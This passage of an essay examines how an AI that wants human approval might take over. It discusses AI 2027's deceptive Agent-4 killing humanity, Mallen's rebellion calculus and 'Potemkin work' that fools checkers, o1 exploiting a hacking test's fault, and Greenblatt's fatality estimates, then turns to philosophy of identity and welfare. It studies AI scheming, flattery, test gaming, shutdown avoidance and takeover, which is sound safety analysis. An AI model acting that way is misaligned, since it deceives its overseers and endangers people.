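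How much this difference helps depends on what counts as approval. Petersen asks whether something still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, an AI that maximises paperclips is much less dangerous, because it has to leave some paper and some people to use it. Likewise, if approval counts only when it could have been withheld, an AI gains nothing from the approval of a creature that can't disapprove. Petersen thinks an AI would have to work out such details for itself, because nobody could program them all in advance. It might choose the stricter meaning, but training on button presses gives it little reason to.

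The comparison also leaves out competition. A farmer who spends more on his hens loses customers to one who spends less, but an AI that controlled everything would have no competitors. If it wanted the largest possible total, it would still limit the resources it used on each responder, because it could use the rest to support more of them. If its goal was limited, it might not do this.

In another respect, the comparison with farming makes the AI's likely behaviour look too kind. Some people object to how farms treat chickens and press farmers to improve. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this pressure exists only because somebody with power cares about chickens for their own sake. After a takeover, people would need an AI with power to care about them in the same way.

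### The creatures in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes bred responders in a detailed story about the near future. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4, which secretly works against the company and builds successors loyal to Agent-4. The successors gain the trust of governments, strike a deal with their Chinese AI counterparts and run a booming economy. At first they build factories around where people live. In 2030 they decide that people are too much of an obstacle and kill nearly all of them with biological weapons.

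Afterwards, factories and laboratories cover the Earth. Among them, bioengineered creatures sit in something like offices, read reports on what is happening and approve of everything. "AI 2027" says that these creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves, and that they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives.

Approval is only a small part of what Agent-4 wants. In a longer account of its goals, *AI 2027* describes a "complicated mess" of drives, mostly to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. The same account suggests how a desire for approval might arise. An earlier model learns that impressing and flattering people helps it complete its tasks. At first it reasons this out each time, but the reasoning takes effort, so training gradually removes it, and the model comes to treat impressing and flattering people as a goal in itself. This would explain the office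 creatures, though *AI 2027* doesn't make the connection.

One reader objected that if Agent-4 wanted something like people around, killing everyone and then breeding imitations seemed like a mistake. The reader thought it would surely have been more efficient to take power from people and keep them alive.

The authors replied that they were very uncertain what goals such an AI would have. For their story, they assumed that it has either no concern for living people or a concern that something else can override. Their example is an AI that adds up value across the universe and would accept everyone's death to make industry grow 0.01 percent faster, because it could then reach more galaxies. But they think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps with decent though strange and powerless lives. They wanted to think about the question more.

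This is a large concession about the story's ending, but it doesn't settle the reader's point about efficiency. Suppose, with invented figures again, that producing a bred creature takes 50,000 units and maintaining it takes 5 a day, while a free person takes 100 a day. The creature saves 95 units a day, which recovers the initial 50,000 in about 526 days, even if it approves no more often than the person does. An AI that planned only a year ahead would therefore keep the free person, while one that planned centuries ahead would breed the creature.

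Confining the people who already exist would take 5 units a day from the start, with none needed for breeding. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason for the AI not to kill them, but a poor reason to leave them free. An AI that wanted human-like approvers might sensibly start with the existing humans and control which of them had children, so that each generation was easier to please than the last. The people alive at the takeover could live out their lives, but later generations would not be like them.

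Whether the AI has a reason to keep people alive depends on how many approvers its goal requires. If a few million are enough, it doesn't need most of the world's eight billion people. In the story, it also stores human genomes and brain scans, so it could kill people and still make something like them later.

### An AI that doesn't maximise one total

The formula assumes that the AI adds everything into a single total and maximises it, but trained systems may not work like that. People made this objection in the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book. One commenter cited the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. People also have many goals, such as staying warm, eating and helping friends, and don't constantly weigh them against each other. The commenter wanted everyone to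 stop using paperclip maximisers as examples.

Another commenter replied that natural selection had made human minds messy, but that someone who wrote a mind from scratch could simply give it one goal. That argument is less convincing now, because developers train language models instead of writing them, and training probably produces a mixture of drives.

An AI that satisfices, accepting the first arrangement that provides enough approval, might well leave people alone, because the existing population is the first arrangement it would find. The post also notes that short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfil make long-term investments less worthwhile, and breeding a new kind of person is a very long-term investment. These are good reasons to doubt that every AI that wants approval would rebuild humanity, but they apply only to an AI that is easily satisfied or impatient, and one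 with a mixture of drives may be neither.

How the AI combines its drives matters as well. Suppose it gives 1 percent of its concern to approval and 99 percent to research. If it simply adds the two together, it spends its whole budget on whichever gives more value per unit, and the other gets nothing. But it may care less about each further gain in something it already has plenty of. One simple way to write this is

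value = 0.01 × log(approvals) + 0.99 × log(research)

If approvals and research each grow in proportion to what the AI spends on them, its best plan is to spend exactly 1 percent of its budget on approval, no matter how much research the other 99 percent would produce. With a budget of 1,000,000 units, that is 10,000 units, enough to support 100 free people. A superintelligence with the resources of a solar system could support everyone alive with far less than 1 percent of them.

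But the AI uses that 1 percent to get approval, and it still gets more from responders who need fewer resources. The same 10,000 units would support 2,000 confined people, who would give 2 million approvals a day instead of 2,000. This is roughly the situation of Agent-4, which has a minor drive for approval and satisfies it with creatures in offices. A mixture of drives would protect ordinary people only if one of the drives was about the people themselves, not just their approval.

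## Reasons such a system might leave ordinary people alone

An AI that wants reactions from people might want so little that people could satisfy it and stay in charge. It might also care slightly about the people themselves, enough not to cage or rebuild them. Researchers have debated both possibilities, but mostly for misaligned AIs in general, so some of their conclusions need adjusting for an AI that wants approval.

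### Wants that people could grant

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that people could often give a fitness-seeker, an AI that wants to do well in training, nearly everything it wants using very few resources. If it wants a high score on its current task, developers can record one. Fitness-seekers are also bad at conspiring with each other, because each wants a score for its own task and would report another's misbehaviour if that raised its own score.

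In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen proposes that developers deliberately satisfy these wants, which he compares to hunger. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but a good person can have it, and it becomes dangerous mainly when someone has to steal to eat. Developers would guarantee the AI most of what it wants on every task, and withhold this if they caught the AI undermining them.

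The effect is easy to calculate if getting everything it wants is worth 1 to the AI and a failed rebellion is worth 0. Let s be the share that developers promise, q the AI's confidence that they will pay, and p its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed. The AI rebels when

p > s × q

If developers promise an AI 99 percent of what a successful takeover would give it, and the AI is 90 percent sure they will keep the promise, it rebels only if it thinks a takeover has more than an 89 percent chance of success. If they promise half, it rebels if it thinks the chance is above 45 percent. Mallen thinks deals like this might have got Magma, the imaginary company in Cotra's story, through its most dangerous period. In the story, Magma punishes the misbehaviour it catches, which mostly teaches its AI, Alex, to hide it better.

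The proposal works better for some goals about human responses than for others. An AI that wants a thumbs up for each answer is easy to satisfy, because people can press a button on request. Sincere approval is harder to offer because people can't produce it on request. If an AI wants as much approval as the future can hold, developers have no way to promise it 99 percent of that amount.

Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity plus $5 for good work, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and wouldn't choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences. Those denials may be true, or the model may give them because it thinks such preferences are unwelcome, and two trials can't show which.

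### How modest wants can still lead to takeover

Giving an AI what it wants in return for cooperation stops working once the AI is strong enough. An AI that is 99.9 percent sure it would win will rebel even if it is 99 percent sure the developers will keep their promise. Mallen expects a vastly superhuman fitness-seeker to take control because people are unpredictable, and seizing power would secure even a small want more reliably than depending on their goodwill. He accepts that satisfying the AI's wants can only delay a takeover.

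An AI that is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. An assistant that wanted praise, for example, might work for anyone who promised to praise it. Another AI, or a group of people seeking power, could make that promise, and it would be credible if they looked likely to win.

Its wants may not stay modest, either. Among thousands of copies, one might acquire a long-term aim by chance, or because somebody gave it an enormously ambitious task, and could then pass the aim on through shared notes or memory. Mallen cites as a precedent the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler", which he describes as a stray trait that spread. Long-term aims are more likely to spread this way, because a copy that has one gains by recruiting others, while a copy that wants an immediate high score has little reason to. If nine tenths of an AI's misaligned motivation takes little to satisfy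 and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the nine tenths can even make matters worse, because it leaves the AI free to concentrate on power.

People might also lose control even if the AI they are rewarding never rebels. Mallen worries about what he calls Potemkin work, research that looks excellent wherever anyone checks it and is poor elsewhere. Developers who relied on such research to make the next generation of AIs safe could badly misjudge how safe those AIs were.

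In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky doubts that companies would build easygoing superintelligences. He imagines an AI that escapes to the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its makers would call it a failure and build another. He argues that companies want AIs that can solve hard problems, and that solving them takes tenacity. His evidence is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second fault in the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program, which printed out the answer.

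The agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later went much further to learn about their scoring, but their persistence doesn't show that they wanted anything beyond the task. A fitness-seeker would be just as persistent and might want nothing more once it had its score. Yudkowsky's other arguments are harder to answer. A lazy AI might build a tireless one to serve it, since that could take the least effort in the long run. And if an AI has a hundred drives, just one without an upper limit is enough to make it want all the energy it can get. For example, an AI satisfied with a little approval could still cover the Earth in laboratories if its curiosity had no limit.

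### What it would cost to spare everyone

If an AI wants everything it can get, people survive only if it is willing to give something up for them, though it wouldn't have to give up much. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap just large enough to let that light through. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford the $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it, and the AI would likewise need some other reason to spare the sunlight.

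In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares expects that an AI with no reason to spare people would use plants and animals as fuel, take the sunlight, and get rid of people because they might build a rival superintelligence. He notes that horses still exist, though cars replaced them, because some people like horses. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, as long as it liked them better than any puppets it could make from the same atoms. An AI whose goal could be satisfied by stand-ins for people may well prefer the puppets.

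Paul Christiano replied that Soares had left out the quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding a delay of perhaps a month to keep the Earth habitable. With so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against people could decide whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people readily spend more than that on wild places, distant strangers and gods they doubt exist. Another participant addressed the rival superintelligence, observing that an AI could assign several AI guards to each person using little more energy than that person's body uses.

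Christiano guessed there was a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions. He thought a war between AIs, or a weak AI's struggle to win, was more likely to cause these deaths than a search for fuel. Soares expected one AI to win quickly, so he worried less about such wars. Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans. But if the AI acted on this by building an improved imitation of humanity, he would still say it had killed us.

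### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt gives a numerical estimate for each of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The estimates are personal judgements, and he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, averaged across the ways a takeover could go, and he gives a 25 percent chance that everyone dies.

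He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
| AIs kill people to gain or keep power | no figure | 5% |
| AIs want to kill people or transform them | 8% | 4% |

The last column adds up to roughly his 25 percent chance of extinction. For the second cause, he gives the average share of people killed instead of a chance that many die. That share is about a quarter, if industry hasn't already killed everyone. In the 75 percent of cases without extinction, he expects all the causes together to kill about 35 percent of people. This adds another 26 percentage points, which brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

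His figure for industrial growth rests on his view that protecting people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least the tiny motivation this requires, and a 20 percent chance that a tiny motivation isn't enough. That gives people a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of surviving industrial growth. He raises this to about 75 percent because the AIs might care much more than the minimum, or might not want to expand quickly. He roughly guesses that about 60 percent of the motivation would come from trade, in which other powerful beings such as aliens reward the AIs for sparing people, and 40 percent from the AIs' own concern.

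Greenblatt also explains how a tiny motivation to spare people could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept a month's delay, though it would also care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals. Several AIs might be in a race where none could slow down without falling behind. Or an AI might never get round to acting on the motivation, much as companies neglect cheap good deeds unrelated to their business. Even if the motivation worked, the AI might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, because that would be easier than preserving the Earth.

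One critic of the notes, also guessing, put the expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 percent. The critic reasoned that people would resist if the oceans were boiling, and that an AI strong enough to beat them would probably exterminate them to end the threat. Greenblatt has answered similar arguments by pointing out that human coups usually kill only a small share of the population. Others reply that coup leaders want living subjects, while an AI has no use for them. But an AI that wants reactions from living people does have a use for them, as a coup leader does.

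### Motives aimed at people

AIs with goals about human responses belong mainly in the last row of Greenblatt's table. One of his examples of transforming humanity is an AI rewiring everyone's brain so that they highly approve of it, which he counts as death. His figures of 8 percent and 4 percent are low because he thinks few AIs would have such a motive. An AI could easily pick up a proxy that involves people, since they feature heavily in training, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably settle on a goal less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive.

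This is reassuring only up to a point. An AI that began by wanting its users' approval might conclude on reflection that it valued approval from any mind. It would then have no special reason to rewire its users or to keep them around. Reflection could also remove a kinder motive. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they mostly wouldn't expect a preference for "free people getting what they want" to survive reflection. Greenblatt needs a reason why reflection would weaken the desire for approval but leave the concern for people intact. One possible reason is that a wish to respect whoever exists is already general, whereas a wish for human approval singles out one species for no obvious reason.

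The figures also cover every kind of takeover, including those by AIs that don't care how people react. If an AI is known to want human approval, the chance that it transforms people must be higher than 8 percent, though Greenblatt doesn't say how much higher. If its goal requires living humans, the other two causes of death become less likely, because the AI has a reason not to poison people with its factories or kill them in a war.

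A reader of Greenblatt's notes was much more pessimistic, and gave only a 1 percent chance that training would make AIs care about people in a way that protected them. If an AI that took over did keep some goal about humans, the reader thought that 99 percent of the time, a figure the reader admitted making up, the result would be crude simulations of people saying "amazing work" all day long. That outcome is still consistent with the efficiency argument if simulations can satisfy the goal.

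### When a slight preference buys nothing

Another commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still not give up a galaxy to keep them. That galaxy may be only a billionth of what the AI can reach, but it contains around a hundred billion stars.

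Greenblatt answered that he meant a stronger kind of caring, where someone would actually give up a small share of what they have. He thinks people often care this much, and says even a fairly committed utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes people but thought it described agents produced by reinforcement learning poorly.

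The commenter's objection holds if the AI adds its drives together, but not if each drive keeps a fixed share of the resources, as in the logarithmic example with approval and research. Training on human writing gives some reason to expect fixed shares, because the people who wrote it often behave that way. Nobody has shown that the pattern would persist in an AI that could gain a galaxy's worth of resources.

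If an AI's tiny preferences count, its odd ones count too. The commenter listed things an AI might want to do with the Earth instead of preserving it, such as making it beautiful, growing its economy or filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. The last seems quite plausible for a system trained as an assistant, and it would give the AI a reason to keep giving people problems. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for motives like these, and that an AI could do something strange to the Earth and still keep everyone alive using few resources.

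### Respecting people or using them

For an AI that wants approval, the most important disagreement is about what caring slightly about people would involve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort any weak preference it has about people. They compare this to conservation. People want to preserve nature, but many would, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it too. Soares made a similar point in his reply to Greenblatt, adding that existing people probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy such a preference.

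Yudkowsky and Soares think that things could end badly even if an AI wanted people to get what they want. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes how people care about weaker creatures. Some people like how cows look, and better-looking cows could satisfy that taste. But people also care a little about cows getting what cows want. Someone who cares in this way tries a different kind of help if the creatures hate the help on offer. An AI with the same attitude could avoid doing something people thought as bad as murder by asking them and accepting the answer, without needing a complete theory of human welfare.

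Soares worried more about creatures that agree to be changed than about creatures that refuse. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might accept each of a long series of changes and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He doubted that an AI would check for this unless it cared about people in a particular way. Christiano answered that respect for others usually includes respect for their independence, and that an AI could avoid killing everyone without first working out what people would want after ideal reflection. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved a little towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred. This brought him closer to Christiano on whether people would survive, but not on what would happen to them.

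They also disagreed about how common real respect is. Christiano's main evidence is that people, he thinks, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He sees no reason for AIs to be a million times less kind, particularly when developers train them to imitate people and treat people well. Soares doubts that people are kind in the required sense. He suspects that a powerful humanity would rather teach fish the meaning of friendship than give fish what they want. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested a harder test involving a planet of conscious beings who believe that they and their children should all become paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would want to stop them by force.

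These examples give some support to both views. People leave weaker creatures alone when they give up little by doing so, but they also interfere when the creatures' wishes appal them, and nobody knows what an AI would find appalling. Kind words from an AI don't settle the question, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified their harmful advice by appealing to the user's own good.

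An AI's response to a refusal would reveal more about its goals. Suppose the baker's assistant asked before weakening her taste for criticism, and she said no. If it wanted only her approval, it would have no reason to stop, because changing her would still leave it 29.4 points ahead after a hundred rounds. Her refusal would give an assistant that respected her wishes a reason to stop, and her later contentment wouldn't cancel that reason, because she had refused before it changed her.

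But the assistant would have to value the respect more than those 29.4 points. Greenblatt's figure of a billionth is how much an AI would give up to spare people who are merely in its way. As Greenblatt says, such a small motivation is unlikely to protect them from an AI that wants to do something to them.

How much an AI would have to respect people to leave them free depends on whose approval its goal counts. By the earlier figures, a free person uses 20 times the resources of a confined one and gives 2 percent as many approvals. If the goal also counted newly bred people, an AI with the resources for 8 quadrillion confined responders could leave today's 8 billion people free while giving up only about 0.002 percent of its total approvals. If the goal counted only people alive today, the AI would lose 98 percent of the approvals it could get by confining them. A slight respect for people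 might be enough in the first case but almost certainly not in the second.

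## Which outcomes would count as human survival

How many people an AI takeover would kill depends partly on what counts as killing them. An AI that wanted approval might leave billions of people breathing, after doing something to them that they would have fought to prevent. The ways of satisfying such a goal lead to five main outcomes:

- Over several decades, the AI persuades people to want what it can easily provide, and they become content.
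- It rewires people's brains so that they approve of it.
- It holds people captive and makes them show delight, as the fictional chatbot Mink does.
- It breeds descendants who approve of everything, like the office creatures in *AI 2027*.
- It runs simulations that produce the reaction it wants and do little else.

Whether people survive one of these outcomes is a separate question from how well they live afterwards. Someone could believe that rewired people are the same people but that their lives have become worthless, or that the original people died and happier ones replaced them.

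### Greenblatt's definition of death

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research use a broad definition of death. Besides ordinary death, it includes any change an AI makes to a person without her informed consent, if she would consider the change at least as bad as death or if it makes her an extremely different person. His example is someone whose preferences have changed so much that she acts very differently. He therefore counts rewiring people to approve of an AI as killing them, even if their bodies stay alive.

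He defines extinction as the death, in this sense, of every human in the universe within 300 years of a takeover and because of it. The population could therefore stay at eight billion throughout an extinction. But he wouldn't call it extinction if well-informed people chose to stop existing or to turn themselves into something quite unlike humans.

Captives who keep their own minds are alive by this definition, though Greenblatt notes that living people could end up as badly off as the dead, or worse. Simulated people whom an AI invents from nothing don't count as human survival, because he excludes human-like beings that don't really derive from people alive now. Bred descendants do derive from people alive now, so whether they count depends on whether they are still human. *AI 2027* compares its creatures to corgis, and someone who wanted to save wolves wouldn't accept corgis instead,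 even though dogs and wolves can still interbreed.

People whom an AI persuaded to change are harder to classify. They may have agreed to every change, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could get people to agree to almost anything. Whether they count as having survived depends on whether their consent was informed.

### What consent would have to mean

Greenblatt's readers argued about consent for uploads, which are digital emulations of a person's brain. He counts an upload as death if the AI makes it without the person's consent and she wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, for example because she strongly dislikes what happens to her afterwards. He doesn't count an upload as death if she accepts it.

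One reader imagined an AI manoeuvring people into choosing between dying, living at some ordinary standard, and becoming uploads who live perhaps a thousand times better. The reader thought most people would choose uploading, but called this ambiguous consent at best. The reader also guessed that most people, given their current beliefs, would see uploading as closer to death than to survival, but that most fully informed people wouldn't.

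Greenblatt agreed that uploads that people accept only afterwards are messy to classify, but said the question made little difference to his numbers. He thinks an AI that cared slightly about people would avoid uploading anyone who considered it death, since keeping that person's body alive takes few extra resources. Another reader pointed out that an AI could store uploads and never run them. Greenblatt counts that as death too, though he expects that an AI with any reason to run them would. A third reader said that many religious people would rather die than live as an upload in an alien zoo.

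The phrase "on reflection" has the same problem as Bob's conversion, since a rewired baker would sincerely endorse her rewiring. A fair test would use her judgement from before the rewiring, informed by someone other than the AI. People whom an AI has persuaded over thirty years may have no such judgement, because the AI supplied much of what they know.

### Whether the same person is still there

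According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century think a person continues to exist as long as enough of her psychology does. Others think she continues as long as her body or organism does. On this second view, an AI can persuade people, rewire them or lock them up without ending their existence.

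The encyclopedia also warns about an ambiguity in ordinary speech. When we say that someone has become a different person since her illness, we assume that she still exists and has changed. Greenblatt's "extremely different person" may likewise have survived. His definition measures how much people would object to a change, which is sensible to estimate, but a person can survive a change that is as bad as death.

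Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defines the psychological view precisely. A person is psychologically connected to her earlier self to the extent that particular mental features carry over directly, as when she remembers an earlier experience, acts on an earlier intention or keeps an earlier belief. Connectedness is strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many direct connections as there are over a day in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. On this view, someone today is the same person as someone decades ago if such a chain links them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is linked to the earlier person in the same way.

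Parfit considers several views about what kind of cause psychological continuity requires. On the narrowest, a person can remain continuous even if ageing or experience radically changes their character, but not if a surgeon makes an unwanted change by tampering with their brain. Rewired people would then lose the continuity that persuaded people keep. Persuasion by a superintelligence is hard to classify, because it works through ordinary experience but could be as deliberate and unwelcome as surgery. Parfit prefers wider views, which don't require the normal cause. On those, the main question is how much of a person's psychology carries over.

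To show why this question may have no yes-or-no answer, Parfit imagines a surgeon with a row of switches. Each switch replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. After one switch, Parfit is a little more bad-tempered but clearly still exists. After all of them, none of his psychology is left, but it is hard to believe that any single switch ends his existence.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case to argue that the patient survives every change to his mind. If the surgeon also planned to torture him, it would not comfort him to hear that he would first lose his memories and come to believe he was Napoleon. Parfit answers with another series of operations, in which surgeons replace more and more of the patient's cells until the result is a copy of the film star Greta Garbo. Neither his body nor his mind continues in the last case, so he can't have survived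 it, yet there is no plausible point at which he died. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases the question of whether the patient survives is empty, like asking exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, because someone who knew which of the patient's features would carry over would know everything there was to know.

If Parfit is right, a person would clearly survive if an AI changed only her opinion of it, but little except her body would survive if the AI replaced her whole character. Many people whose minds an AI had altered could fall between these two cases.

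### Why slow change is the hard case

Suppose an AI gradually persuades the baker out of her old tastes, beliefs and attachments, so that each month she loses 1 percent of what remains of her original psychology. After 20 years she has 0.99²⁴⁰ of it left, or about 9 percent, and after 40 years less than 1 percent. But each day she is strongly connected to the person she was the day before, so she has the continuity that Parfit's criterion requires, and under that criterion she did not die on any of those days.

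Ordinary life works in much the same way. Parfit had far fewer psychological connections with himself twenty years earlier than with himself the day before, and he hadn't died in between. He imagines people who never die but whose memories, plans and character fade over about 500 years. In one sense they are immortal, but they have reason not to think of all that time as a single life.

Parfit argues that connectedness matters to us as well as continuity. A person could stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity, and she has good reason to dread that. Parfit quotes Proust, who feared losing his friends and feared even more that he would one day not mind having lost them. An AI that made people content with anything would make them stop minding such losses, as Proust feared.

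But losing connections can be welcome. Parfit imagines hypnosis that removes his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and his memories of a wretched life, and he would count that as a gain. He suggests that the value of a changed future self depends on how closely she is connected to the present self and whether the present self thinks well of her new features. This explains much of the difference between growing up and falling under an AI's influence. People who grow up are glad to lose many of the traits they lose, whereas an AI whose goal is approval removes whatever makes people hard to please, including the baker's appetite for honest criticism.

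Simulations built from scans of real people raise a different problem. Parfit thinks having an exact replica would be about as good as ordinary survival, even if one's own body died. Others disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common version of the psychological view on which nobody survives as two people at once. On that view, if an AI made a million copies of the baker, none of them would be her. An AI whose only goal was her smile might also simulate little else, and the result would have almost no connection with her on any psychological view.

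### Smiles without happiness

People could survive and still not have lives worth living. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. Desire-satisfaction theorists think a life goes better when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and some control over one's own life.

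| Outcome | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded people | Good, if they are as happy as they say | Good by their new desires, often bad by their old ones | Mixed, depending on what they gave up |
| Rewired people | Good, if approving feels pleasant | Good by their new desires, bad by their old ones | Poor in knowledge and self-direction |
| Captives showing delight | Anything from bliss to agony | Terrible, unless the AI also changes what they want | Terrible |
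| Bred descendants | Good, if approving feels pleasant | Good, if they want only what they get | Poor, unless they also have friends and real work |
| Simulations of a reaction | Nothing, unless they feel something | Nothing, unless they want something | Probably nothing |

The first column has so many conditions because a person's expression may not match what she feels. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne produced smiles by applying electric currents to people's faces. An AI whose goal was smiles could do the same, and a captive could be in agony while her smile fully met the AI's goal. The AI would have a reason to relieve her pain only if the pain spoiled the smile and relieving it was the easiest fix; if numbing a nerve in her face worked better, the AI would do that instead.

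A goal that refers to approval or pleasure itself is safer in this respect, because the AI can't meet it by moving muscles. But a creature might approve of something without enjoying it, as a tired judge might approve a document, so real approval doesn't guarantee a pleasant life. Only a goal about pleasure would give the AI a direct reason to make anyone feel good, and only if the AI understood pleasure correctly.

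### The experience machine

Suppose the people who remain really are happy. The philosopher Robert Nozick designed a thought experiment to test whether happiness is enough. In the 1989 version, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you forget that you chose to enter. Friendly aliens run the machines and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

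Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, 84 percent in one study and 71 percent in another. Nozick's original text, *The Experience Machine*, explains the refusal by saying that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain sort of person. He calls someone floating in the tank an "indeterminate blob", because there is no answer to whether she is brave or kind, and he calls plugging in a kind of suicide. If he is right, a person kept in permanent bliss by an AI has lost something that bliss can't replace, and perhaps has not survived as herself.

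Philosophers long treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several reasons to doubt it. In the study that reported the 84 percent figure, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others refused because they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay outside but doesn't show that the life inside would be bad for them.

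People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. In one version of a study by Felipe De Brigard, people imagined they were already in a machine and could leave, and only 13 percent chose reality. Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had spent half her life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more, and 55 percent chose the machine. These results weaken the argument but do little to vindicate hedonism, since almost half of Weijers's participants thought the stranger should choose reality.

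People tend to prefer their present situation, so today's people may reject life as contented, altered people mainly because it is unfamiliar. Altered people would reject a return to normal just as firmly for the same reason, so their refusal would be no evidence that the AI had done them good.

A variation on the thought experiment is closer to rewiring. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. Rewired people would likewise still see the AI's factories, but would feel pleased about them. The survey suggests that many people object less to feelings that don't fit the facts than to false experiences. It is less clear whether they would accept a pill that somebody else slipped into their food, or one that made them pleased about losing their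 freedom.

If an AI kept people content by lying to them about its plans, they would be happy in the same way as the businessman in a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. Many readers find his life worse than that of a man with identical experiences whose family really did love him. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that such comparisons confuse how good a life is for the person with how much good it does in the world.

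### Wanting what one gets

Desire-satisfaction theories seem to explain why the experience machine is bad for most people, since most people want to live in the real world. But some people want to plug in, and these theories imply that the machine would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual assumption that desire theories escape Nozick's objection.

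An AI that can change desires makes the difficulty much worse, because under a simple desire theory, making people want what they already have counts as a success. People changed in this way want the world to be as the AI has made it, so their desires are satisfied, and they aren't deceived.

Philosophers have already described a milder form of this problem. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences adaptive if people adjust them, without noticing, to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000) to malnourished women in rural India who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them that things could be better. She concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, and proposed a list of things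 that everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and planning their own lives.

Critics usually object that adjusting one's preferences to one's circumstances is often wise. Someone who can no longer run may come to love chess, and it would be insulting to tell her that her new preference doesn't count. Elster allowed for this by distinguishing the fox's unconscious adjustment from deliberately trying to change one's own desires. Critics of Nussbaum also ask who has the authority to draw up a list for everyone else.

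That objection is somewhat weaker when an AI is in control. The women in Nussbaum's example changed their minds once they had more information, which suggests that their earlier contentment was shallow. People whom an AI had only persuaded might do the same if they could talk to outsiders. But an AI that rewired people could make them keep approving even after they learned every relevant fact. Standard tests for adaptive preferences would then detect no problem.

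The idea of adaptive preferences fits bred descendants less well, because they never wanted anything else. It is also hard to say that the AI harmed them, because if it hadn't bred them to approve, it would have bred someone else and they would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Objective-list theorists can still say that such creatures live worse lives than people do, and that the AI could have created beings with better lives. If the AI wrongs any particular people, they seem to be those alive now, many of whom want children and grandchildren who can think for themselves.

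### Suffering among the stand-ins

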